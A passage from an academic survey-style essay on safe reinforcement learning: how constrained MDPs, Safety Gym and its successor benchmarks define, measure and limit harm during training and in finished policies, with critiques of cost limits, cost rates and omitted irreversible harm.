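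Memory also makes it possible to limit the probability that something ever goes wrong. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, define a variable that is 1 when the system first leaves a safe set and 0 at every other step. Its expected total is the probability of ever leaving the set, so an ordinary CMDP constraint can limit that probability. Geibel and Wysotzki's error states work the same way, except that here the episode does not have to end at the first error. Under such a limit, a robot meant to work indefinitely could not always take B, because it would eventually fall with probability 1. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews several other methods that add memory to the state, including some for limits that must hold at every step with certainty.

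Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in their 2019 paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They mention constraints on CVaR and on probabilities as possible extensions of the CMDP. They also call the range of constraints that suitable cost functions can express "quite vast", and present this as a consequence of the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward functions can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes.

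### Limits of translation

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, cast doubt on the reward hypothesis. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward based only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as a constrained objective. They reach similar conclusions for most risk-sensitive tasks and for instructions such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can easily make one chosen route optimal, for example by rewarding the robot only when it takes D. Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of the other policies matters too, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. Their result does not rule out the translations above, which use separate cost functions, extra memory or a changed reward.

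Some translations between formalisms are only approximate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) shows that a suitable limit on expected total cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm, but that the two are not equivalent. Suppose a robot scrapes the wall ten times on one day in a hundred and never on other days. Its chance of a scrape on a given day is 1%, which satisfies a 5% limit on the probability, but it averages 0.1 scrapes a day, which breaks a limit of 0.05 on the expected number.

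Wachi and colleagues studied how seven common types of constraint relate to one another. They showed, for example, that an agent can treat a limit on total cost as a limit on each step if it tracks its remaining budget. They offered only a stricter approximation of a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Their framework does not cover constraints on variance or on the agent's ability to return.

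The ability to return is also hard to express as a cost in practice, because calculating whether the agent could get back requires a model. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid experiments, the correction for uncertainty was about twice as large as necessary. The difficulty of expressing returnability as a cost could partly explain any neglect of irreversible harm.

Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the other omissions. A cost for the flowerbed is as easy to write as a cost for the wall, and CVaR of a trip's reward needs only the change of reward shown above. Yet most methods that learn safely by interacting with an environment limit expected total cost, according to *Safe Score Matching* (2026). About half of the methods that Wachi and colleagues list do so. They also report that the algorithms in widely used software libraries mostly limit total cost, either on average or with certainty.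 Methods for the other five types of constraint have code only from their own authors, or none at all.

This evidence shows that the field has a default, but not that the default changed what researchers studied. A constrained MDP can express all the harms in the example, so limits on what it can express do not explain why researchers would overlook any of them. If the formalism does steer research, it must do so through defaults and habits, such as the costs researchers usually write down and the algorithms they can download.

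## Safety Gym and the case for one standard formalism

On 21 November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe exploration. The field had not yet agreed on a formalism, and in the accompanying paper Ray and colleagues proposed "to standardize constrained RL [reinforcement learning] as the main formalism for safe exploration". OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), that the first step was to decide what to measure, which meant that "we need to pick a formalism".

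Dario Amodei, one of the paper's three authors, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which in 2016 described several approaches side by side, including risk-sensitive criteria and learning from human demonstrations. By 2019 the lack of a standard made it hard to tell which methods were best, because researchers tested them in different environments and evaluated them differently. Ray and colleagues also expected the problem to become more urgent, because they thought simulators would not capture complex situations such as dealings with people, and agents would therefore increasingly train in the real world.

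### The argument for constraints

Ray and colleagues start from the view that a designer should specify safety separately from the task. They define constrained reinforcement learning very broadly, as the search for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}J_r(\pi),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and $\Pi_C$ is the set of acceptable policies. At first they leave open how the designer constructs this set. It could be the set of policies that are likely to get the agent home, so Moldovan and Abbeel's method fits the definition too. Ray and colleagues then adopt the constrained MDP, which limits expected costs. Separating safety from the task is a good reason to adopt the broad definition, but it does not favour expected costs over other ways of defining the set.

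*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, also argues that constraints match engineering practice. In system safety, the discipline behind NASA's safety rules, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Joshua Achiam, a co-author of the paper, describes this practice in more detail in his 2021 thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers judge a risk by its severity and frequency. They analyse hazards throughout a system's life, and they treat safety as a property of the whole system because sound components can interact dangerously.

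A constrained MDP can reflect severity if the designer gives worse harms higher costs, and its thresholds resemble limits on how often accidents may happen. But it has no counterpart to hazard analysis, the work of finding out what could go wrong, which someone must do before writing the cost function. The resemblance is also weaker where engineers need a guarantee. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places reinforcement learning methods that encourage safety without guaranteeing it at Level I, the weakest on its scale.

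The most practical argument for constraints is that a designer can't know in advance what fixed penalty to set for harm. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose that reckless driving earns the car an extra 2 per trip and raises the chance of a collision by 10 percentage points. Reckless driving is then profitable if the fine is below 20, but the designer can't calculate that threshold without knowing how much the car will gain by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

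This is a real advantage, and Achiam and colleagues' experiments with fixed penalties had already shown the need for it. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe throughout training. An adjustable penalty doesn't either, since it goes up only after the agent has had too many collisions. They write that constraints solve both problems if the agent also satisfies them while exploring, which assumes a solution to safe exploration. They acknowledge elsewhere that formulating the problem as a constrained MDP does not by itself provide a way to satisfy the constraints during exploration.

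Ray and colleagues argue for setting a threshold, rather than treating less harm as always better, because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for the torque on a robot's joints, but much less so for collisions with people, where the only natural saturation point is zero.

Finally, Ray and colleagues argue that constrained methods scale, citing six earlier studies as evidence that these methods work with deep neural networks on complex control tasks. Moldovan and Abbeel's original algorithm did not scale in this way. But by 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues had trained neural networks to return simulated robots to their starting positions, so the need to scale was not enough to rule out reversibility.

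### The case against the rivals

Ray and colleagues reject safety criteria based only on the return, such as a limit on its variance, a minimum return or a risk measure, because they use a single number to measure both task performance and safety. The delivery robot's reward, for example, had the same CVaR whether or not the robot scraped the wall.

Ray and colleagues have a good argument against risk measures of reward, but it does not apply to risk measures of a separate cost. Their paper mentions one of these, the CVaR of cost, as a possible extension. But the benchmark's standard problem limits only the expected total cost, to 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy can meet this limit and still cause rare disasters, as Keswani and colleagues pointed out.

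Ray and colleagues take their objection to ergodicity from a 2014 overview of safe exploration by Pecka and Svoboda. An agent forbidden to enter any state it can't return from must avoid good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Ray and colleagues, whose benchmark tasks all involve robots, concede that reversibility can be a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems, but consider it irrelevant in many other settings.

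*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises a stricter safety requirement than the one Moldovan and Abbeel proposed. It describes their agent as safe only if it can get back to every state it visits. Moldovan and Abbeel required only a high enough probability of returning home, and a designer can define "home" so that useful changes don't count as a failure to return. Deciding which changes to allow takes judgement, but so does writing a cost function.

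The case for constraints did not require the field to drop reversibility. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that reversibility is too strict to be the sole test of safety. A cost function is too permissive, because it allows every harm that its designer forgot, so each can compensate for the other's weakness. Turchetta and colleagues had already combined them in 2016, when they required a simulated rover to avoid steep slopes and to keep a way back. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) listed the ability to return, a minimum reward and a side constraint as possible formulations of the same problem.

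### Whether constraints only move the problem

Some AI safety researchers doubted that constraints helped with alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. They thought constraints only moved the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function, which a designer can also get wrong.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn goals from human judgements, since those methods can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward function for assembling widgets may be of little use for doodads, but a rule against hitting people applies to both tasks.

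This seems right for general prohibitions, which are also the ones a designer is least likely to forget. It helps less with specific hazards, such as the flowerbed on the delivery robot's route. The paper leaves experiments with learned costs to future work. The benchmark gives every agent a cost function that is correct by definition, so a better score does not resolve the critics' objection.

In his thesis, Achiam later criticised researchers who had concluded that specifying behaviour is so hard that they should ignore established engineering methods altogether. But he also acknowledged that even the best constrained algorithm could not make an AI system give reliable medical advice unless somebody had first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

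### The tasks

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Every combination comes in a version without constraints and two versions with them, one of which is much more crowded with dangers. That makes 18 constrained environments. They contain five kinds of danger:

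- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. They have no physical effect.
- Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects. The robot should not touch or move them.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Buttons are dangers when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects that the robot should not touch.

The robot detects its surroundings through simulated lidar, with separate readings for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to tell a vase from a pillar by sight. At each step the cost $c_t$ is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. The software can report a separate cost for each kind of danger, but the experiments combine them all into one constraint:

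$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}c_t\Big]\le 25 .$$

The software rearranges the objects at random at the start of each episode. Ray and colleagues designed it this way because agents could do well on many earlier benchmarks without learning anything general, for example by memorising a route.

Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to the designer instead of fixing it in the software. They used 25 for every robot and task. In later experiments in Achiam's thesis, the threshold on one of the button tasks is 50 for Car and 200 for Doggo. There is no obvious reason to accept four times as much contact with the same dangers from a four-legged robot. The thresholds probably reflect what the algorithms could achieve on each task, not how much contact is safe enough.

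### What the tasks do not record

Most of these design choices make the benchmark easier to use, but each removes some distinction between harms. Because the cost at each step is 0 or 1, brushing against a vase counts as much as running into a gremlin at full speed, and hitting two objects at once counts no more than hitting one. Because the cost adds up over steps, one accident that lasts 25 steps counts as much as 25 that last one step each. Because there is only one constraint, a robot can use up its whole cost allowance on gremlins, even if a designer would worry far more about moving objects than about circles on the ground.

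Some of the environments even contain a failure mode that the cost function omits. The easier constrained version of the goal task has one vase, and the easier pushing task has a pillar. These objects make the tasks a little harder, but an agent that hits them gets the same safety score as one that goes around them.

The most important omission is permanent loss. Every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, whatever the robot does, so no accident can disable it. A Car that hits a gremlin at step 10 still has 990 steps to earn reward. The next episode resets the robot and randomises the layout. Random layouts were a sensible way to test generalisation, but together with the reset they prevent damage from carrying over between episodes. An agent therefore gains nothing by protecting its ability to keep working.

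The constrained MDP itself does not require any of this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) sets out a version in which an unsafe state ends the episode, as an error state did for Geibel and Wysotzki. The paper also defines states that are already lost before the accident happens. If $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, the pair is $p$-irrecoverable when

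$$\min_\pi\mu^\pi(s,a)\ge p .$$

A car going too fast to stop before a wall is irrecoverable in this sense while it is still several metres away. An agent trained on such a cost has a reason to avoid that situation as well as the crash. Safety Gym could have included terminal accidents of this kind without changing the formalism. Its failure to represent permanent loss therefore comes from its tasks and the way they restart, and is weak evidence against constrained MDPs as such.

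### Three metrics

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which covers all of training:

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of steps}} .$$

The cost rate makes Safety Gym a benchmark for safe exploration as well as for safe final policies, because it counts every unsafe step, including those that happen before the agent has learned anything. Earlier studies had often compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. The cost rate also lets researchers compare training runs of different lengths, though Ray and colleagues warn that a much longer run could "average away" early harm.

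Episodes last 1,000 steps and have a cost limit of 25, so the target cost rate is 0.025 per step. Point and Car train for ten million steps, so an agent that meets the target exactly performs 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trains for a hundred million steps, which allows 2.5 million. That many unsafe steps are harmless in a simulator, but the target is far from the real-world training that motivated the paper, in which certain errors are supposed to be unacceptable.

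The paper acknowledges another weakness of the cost rate. An agent whose cost stays at 25 has the same cost rate as one that swings between 0 and 50, although the second exceeds the limit in half of its episodes. An agent that is unsafe on a quarter of its first million steps and never again also meets the target, with a cost rate of 0.025 after ten million steps, even though its average cost in those early episodes was 250, ten times the limit. Safe exploration, as Wendl and colleagues define it, requires the expected cost to stay within the limit in every episode, while the cost rate checks only the average over all episodes.

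It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a saturation point. If harm below the threshold doesn't matter, a measure of safety should count only the harm above it. Ray and colleagues considered such measures but rejected them because, they argued, equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. That describes collisions better than a saturation point does, but it undermines their reason for preferring a threshold.

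Safety Gym ranks any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that respects it, however much reward either earns. Between two agents that respect the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, one ranks higher if it has a higher return and no higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate and no lower return.

### The results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms: PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which ignore cost; a Lagrangian version of each; and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

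To average results over very different tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each score by PPO's score on the same task. For constraint violation, they used the amount by which average cost exceeded the limit of 25, so an agent within the limit scores 0 and PPO scores 1. The table shows the averages over all 18 constrained environments at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Constraint violation | Cost rate |
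|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up most of the reward. CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return but removed only about 40% of its excess cost. The ranking rule therefore places the Lagrangian methods above CPO, which contradicts the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out the learned predictor of danger that CPO used in some of the earlier experiments. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds and tuned the settings by hand, so they warned against treating the scores as the best each kind of algorithm could achieve.

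The averages hide large differences between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return and had almost no excess cost. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian also nearly met the limit, but its return was 0.0. Unconstrained agents could learn to control Doggo, and constrained agents could control simpler robots, but none of the constrained algorithms learned to make Doggo walk safely. This failure qualifies the claim that constrained methods scale. Under the ranking rule, an agent that stays within the limit but accomplishes nothing still ranks above a useful one that slightly exceeds it.

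Safety Gym was still a useful test of algorithms. It exposed a weakness in a method that one of its designers had helped invent, and Achiam writes in his thesis that this result led to work on better Lagrangian methods instead. The benchmark changed the direction of research, though only from one algorithm for constrained MDPs to another.

Ray and colleagues also pointed out that standard methods that learn without a model or a memory of past experience must keep having accidents in order to learn about them, however well they are tuned. They recommended research on agents with models or memory, which reversibility also requires. By 2021 Achiam judged that Safety Gym could be used to test whether a learning procedure was well designed, but that it was "not useful for evaluating the safety of a system aimed at deployment", because its dangers were crude versions of those in robotics and did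 not represent other fields.

### A benchmark with a hidden safety score

Two years before Safety Gym, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a benchmark on a different principle. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten squares and cover eight safety problems. The agent usually loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which scores what the designer wants, including safety. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification if the performance function differs from the reward, and one of robustness if the two are identical.

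In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment to test language models, reports a reward of 45 for the short route but a hidden score of 35, because leaving the box in a corner incurs a penalty of 10. The longer route scores 43 on both. An agent that only maximises reward therefore takes the short route, and both deep learning agents that Leike and colleagues trained ignored whether the box could be moved back.

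This cannot happen in Safety Gym, where evaluators measure harm by the same cost that the environment reports during training. Leike and colleagues thought specification problems should have priority because an agent has an incentive to become more robust, which brings more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

A hidden score has drawbacks as a research tool, however. The agent can succeed only if it has a general tendency to avoid side effects, and a researcher who looks at the score can easily build the right answer for that task into the agent. Leike and colleagues wrote a separate performance function for each environment and said that finding general versions was mostly an open problem. Safety Gym made the problem more "doable," in Fujimura's terms, by offering tasks of graded difficulty and a cost that researchers could immediately try to reduce with existing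 algorithms.

The two benchmarks treat safe exploration more similarly than this contrast suggests. Leike and colleagues test it in a single environment, an island where a robot must reach a goal without entering the water. They chose the constraint formulation, and the agent can see its distance from the water. The hidden score is identical to the reward. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode, but the next episode starts with a working robot. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a mechanism for using the constraint, so they ignored it.

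Ray and colleagues cited the lack of environments for safe exploration as a reason to build Safety Gym. Leike and colleagues had suggested moving on to three-dimensional worlds with physics. Safety Gym did this and left out the hidden score.

The older benchmark also complicates the claim that the 2019 choice of formalism pushed irreversible harm out of safe exploration. In 2017, Leike and colleagues had already classified the irretrievable box under side effects and represented safe exploration with a constraint. Safety Gym kept this division and provided many more environments for it.

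## What safe reinforcement learning studied after the benchmark

Safety Gym soon became a common test for new algorithms. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) called it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Other groups built successors, partly because Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021. The new benchmarks added robots, tasks and algorithms, but two of them dropped the cost rate, Safety Gym's measure of harm during training.

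### Four successors

In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) gathered tasks from Safety Gym and earlier papers and rebuilt them on a free physics simulator. Four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot) each have four tasks, for a total of 16 environments. In one task, the agent earns reward for running down an avenue and receives a cost when it exceeds a speed limit or crosses the non-solid boundaries at the sides.

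*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated Safety Gym. It tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, and added tasks with camera images and tasks in which several agents control parts of one body. Users can install the benchmark with a single command, and its designers wanted it to be so easy to use that "everyone can focus on algorithm design". The benchmark resembles the standard tools that, in Fujimura's account, make problems doable. It also encourages researchers to look for new solutions to the existing problem rather than new ways of stating it.

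Some of the old difficulties remained. In the harder goal task for Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO, which ignores safety constraints, earned a reward of 42. The eight constrained algorithms all met the cost limit, but none earned more than 0.3. In the easier version, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) earned 30% of PPO's reward while staying within the limit, an improvement on the 2019 results.

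*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also built on Safety Gym. It offers 72 combinations of robots, tasks and dangers, including "ghosts" that slowly chase the robot. It kept the cost rate and set a target cost of zero for every constrained algorithm. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching that target.

The fourth benchmark comes from researchers who work on both control engineering and learning. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, use a pole balanced on a cart and two simplified drones. Their constraints apply at every step:

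$$c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0\quad\text{for every step } i,$$

where $x_i$ is the state of the system and $u_i$ is the controller's input. The software can also give the learner an approximate model of the physics, which most reinforcement learning benchmarks do not do.

| Benchmark | Size | Safety target | Harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 16 environments | Expected total cost below a limit set for each environment | Visible in learning curves, but does not affect the score |
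| Safety-Gymnasium | 54 environments | Expected total cost of at most 25 | A chart of how often cost is above or below the limit, but no cost rate |
| GUARD | 72 test suites | Expected total cost of zero | Cost rate |
| safe-control-gym | Three systems, two tasks | Constraints hold at every step | Share of time in violation, plotted against the amount of training data |

### From harm during training to the finished policy

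Gronauer explicitly put safe exploration outside the scope of Bullet-Safety-Gym and measured safety only at the end of training, because many engineers train a robot in simulation before they transfer the policy to a real machine. In a simulator, failure is acceptable and even desirable, because the agent learns from it. Bullet-Safety-Gym's ranking rule is like Safety Gym's, except that it leaves out the cost rate.

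This is a sensible way to test policies for transfer, but it leaves out a lot of harm that would matter if the robot learned in the real world. In the running task, agents can greatly exceed the cost limit after only a few updates, and the final score does not include this. Gronauer also ran each algorithm with many settings and reported the best, which leaves out accidents in the discarded runs that would also count if the robots were real.

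Ji and colleagues had less reason to drop the cost rate because, like Safety Gym's designers, they expect training to move from simulators into the real world, where safety is paramount. Yet their results tables give only the reward and cost of trained policies. They also examine how much the cost swings around the limit during training, and find that it swings more with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO. This measures an algorithm's stability, not the total harm the agent caused while learning.

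*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared the measures in four benchmarks and listed only Safety Gym and GUARD as using the cost rate. Even in GUARD, some algorithms ignore safety for the first third of training to collect data for a component that later corrects unsafe actions. The cost rate includes the harm from this period, but the formal problem does not forbid it.

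Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, also plot the cost rate over training, but they do not try to prevent every violation while the agent learns. They say that preventing every violation belongs more to optimal control and needs a known model of the environment or a carefully designed safety function. This supports the view that researchers focused on the safety of the finished policy because safe exploration is difficult, rather than because of the formalism.

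The experiments in safe-control-gym support the same conclusion. One of its methods plans with a model of the physics and corrects the model as it collects data. Even though the model's physical parameters started 150% too high, the method learned the tasks with about a tenth of the data that ordinary reinforcement learning needed, or less. It also needed far less data to reduce violations than PPO with an added safety filter. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this data efficiency to the model. Their systems are much simpler than a walking robot among obstacles, so a model is easier to supply.

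Other researchers avoid exploration entirely by using offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides such datasets for tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, among others. Wachi and colleagues point out that this training is inherently safe. But somebody must already have collected the data, so offline learning doesn't help an agent that has to enter an unfamiliar environment.

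The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists each method's date and constraint type, and whether it guarantees safety during training, which allows a rough comparison of methods from before and after the benchmark. The counts in the table cover only the survey's entries for agents that learn by interacting with an environment.

| Type of constraint | Guarantee during training, up to 2019 | Guarantee during training, 2020 to 2023 |
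|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 0 of 3 | 1 of 14 |
| All other types | 8 of 8 | 8 of 15 |
| Total | 8 of 11 | 9 of 29 |

The share of methods with a guarantee during training fell from about three quarters to under a third. This is partly because limits on expected total cost became more common, and methods that use them rarely give such guarantees. But the share also fell among methods with other constraints, so the standard formalism cannot explain the whole decline. The shares are based on a small number of methods, which Wachi and colleagues chose as representative examples, not at random. Work on some of the papers dated 2020 probably began before Safety Gym appeared.

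Researchers were also interested in finished policies before the benchmark, as García and Fernández's 2015 survey shows. Safety Gym's designers tried to counter this interest with the cost rate, so researchers who dropped that measure departed from the benchmark but kept its formalism. Because a constrained MDP defines only the final policy, researchers can easily leave harm during training out of the evaluation, but that does not show that the formalism caused them to do so.

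### The limit of 25

Ji and colleagues kept Safety Gym's limit of 25 and applied it to tasks ranging from a car that pushes a box to a humanoid robot that must obey a speed limit. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable where safety is critical. They argue that using a positive limit confuses how the problem is defined with how the algorithm is set. A safety requirement should come from the application, but researchers can adjust the limit until their algorithm learns something useful.

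They accept that positive limits make sense for some costs, such as battery use or wear. They compared existing algorithms under limits of 0 and 15 to see what a limit does when the cost represents danger. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became much less safe, but their rewards hardly improved. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety declined. The best limit for performance therefore depends on the task, even though the dangers are the same.

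However, a limit of zero creates a technical problem for the Lagrangian method. The method lowers the penalty weight on harm only when cost is below the limit, and cost cannot be below zero, so the weight never falls. The agent may remain unsafe for a long time if the weight starts too low, and it stays too cautious to do the task if the weight becomes too high. A limit of 25 avoids this problem, so researchers have a reason to use it that is unrelated to how much harm is acceptable.

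### How close agents come to zero

Wagner and colleagues require that the agent never enter an unsafe state:

$$P\big(c(s_t)>0\ \text{for some } t\big)=0 .$$

Because costs are never negative, this is equivalent to an expected total cost of zero. The standard formalism can therefore express a hard constraint without additions. The difficulty is finding a policy that satisfies the constraint and still does the task.

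With a cost limit of zero, CPO spends much of its training on steps that only reduce cost, and the agent may never learn the task. Wagner and colleagues measured the direction of CPO's updates in one task and found that most of them left reward unchanged or reduced it.

Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, demands only part of the possible safety improvement at each step. Let $J_c(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of the current policy, and let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost among policies close to it. The next policy must satisfy

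$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),$$

where $\beta$ is 0.75 in the main experiments. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest cost within reach is 20, the next policy must have a cost of at most 25. Among the nearby policies that meet this condition, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest reward. Wagner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this method reaches the lowest possible cost in a finite MDP, and then the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version relies on approximations and has only weaker guarantees.

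They tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks against ten other algorithms, all with a cost limit of zero, for 20 million steps per run. They reported average reward, average cost, the share of episodes without a violation, and a "safe reward" that counts the reward from any episode with a violation as zero. SB-TRPO completed 98% to 100% of episodes without a violation in the task where a car drives in a circle and the two where a simple robot must keep to a speed limit. In the four tasks that involve pushing objects or reaching goals, the share was between 66% and 79%.

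The table shows the results for the Point robot, which has to reach a series of goals.

| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 17 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 9.3 |

SB-TRPO offers a better compromise between safety and task performance here, because the safer algorithms accomplish almost nothing or do worse than if they had taken no action. But it still falls far short of the definition of safety it was designed to meet, and Wagner and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards in deployment.

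The SB-TRPO agent violated the constraint in about a third of its episodes, and those episodes contained about 56 unsafe steps on average. It would still count as safe by Safety Gym's old standard, because its average cost of 18 is below the limit of 25.

A hard constraint does not bring back safe exploration either. Wagner and colleagues make the requirement for the finished policy much stricter but drop the requirement for the learning process. They assume that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting that contains any violations, and they put harm during training outside their scope.

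### Changing how harm adds up

Other researchers changed the form of the constraint. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps. A "steady" agent takes 25 separate unsafe steps in every episode. An "erratic" agent takes 250 unsafe steps in a row in one episode out of ten, and none in the others. Both agents get the same values on Safety Gym's two measures of harm, an average cost of 25 per episode and a cost rate of 0.025. Three of the alternatives that Wachi and colleagues describe compare with the standard limit as follows.

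| Constraint | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost of at most 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Total cost of at most 25 in every episode, with certainty | Passes | Fails |
| At most a 10% chance of any unsafe step in an episode | Fails | Passes |
| No unsafe step, with certainty | Fails | Fails |

The choice between the middle two depends on the kind of harm. If the harm is exposure to heat, the steady agent may do no damage, while the erratic agent may destroy something. If each unsafe step is a collision with a person, the erratic agent's 10% chance of a bad episode may be better than the steady agent's 25 collisions in every episode, though neither is acceptable. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring constraints to hold with certainty usually increases safety and reduces reward.

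Zhang and colleagues apply a limit in every state that the agent visits, because a limit on the episode total suits costs such as energy use better than accidents. They require

$$Q_c^\pi(s_t,a_t)\le\delta\quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $Q_c^\pi$ is the expected discounted cost from that moment on. Under an ordinary limit, an agent can make up for a dangerous episode with several safe ones. Here, a car that is heading for a wall breaks the limit however well it usually drives. The condition also makes the agent look ahead, so that it brakes before a crash becomes unavoidable. But it is still a limit on an average. Zhang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1, which would permit a 10% chance of an accident at the next step if no further cost followed.

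Eckel and colleagues returned to harm during training. They argue that the cost rate overlooks how unsafe steps are distributed, and that a long violation is usually more harmful than several short ones. Short violations near the edge of a forbidden area also teach the agent more about where the edge is. For each batch of episodes $D$, their measure takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, $d_\tau^{\max}$, divides it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$, and keeps the largest value:

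$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right].$$

EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps) is calculated separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour later on cannot hide early harm. It can also be restricted to the worst batches using conditional value at risk.

If each batch contains one episode, the steady agent scores 0.001 and the erratic agent scores 0.025, so the measure distinguishes them. However, the measure also depends on batch size. With ten episodes per batch, the erratic agent's score rises to about 0.16 even though its behaviour is the same, because most batches now include at least one bad episode. Of the algorithms that Eckel and colleagues tested on their own small navigation tasks, some used ten episodes per training round and others used one, which could make their scores hard to compare.

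The measure also assumes that duration indicates severity. That works for heat or radiation, but a robot that hits ten people for one step each gets a lower score than one that stands in a forbidden area for ten steps.

### What the repairs left unchanged

Within a few years, researchers had criticised their own field's standard for its positive limit, its use of averages, and measures that treat one long violation like many short ones. Their papers also introduced algorithms and measures that address each objection.

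Nearly all these changes concern how to add up harm or how much of it to allow. Whoever writes the cost function still decides what counts as harm. Even a limit of zero does not protect the flowerbed on the delivery robot's route if the cost function leaves it out, and none of these measures records whether damage can be repaired. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints omit some safety concerns, such as human needs when people and AI collaborate.

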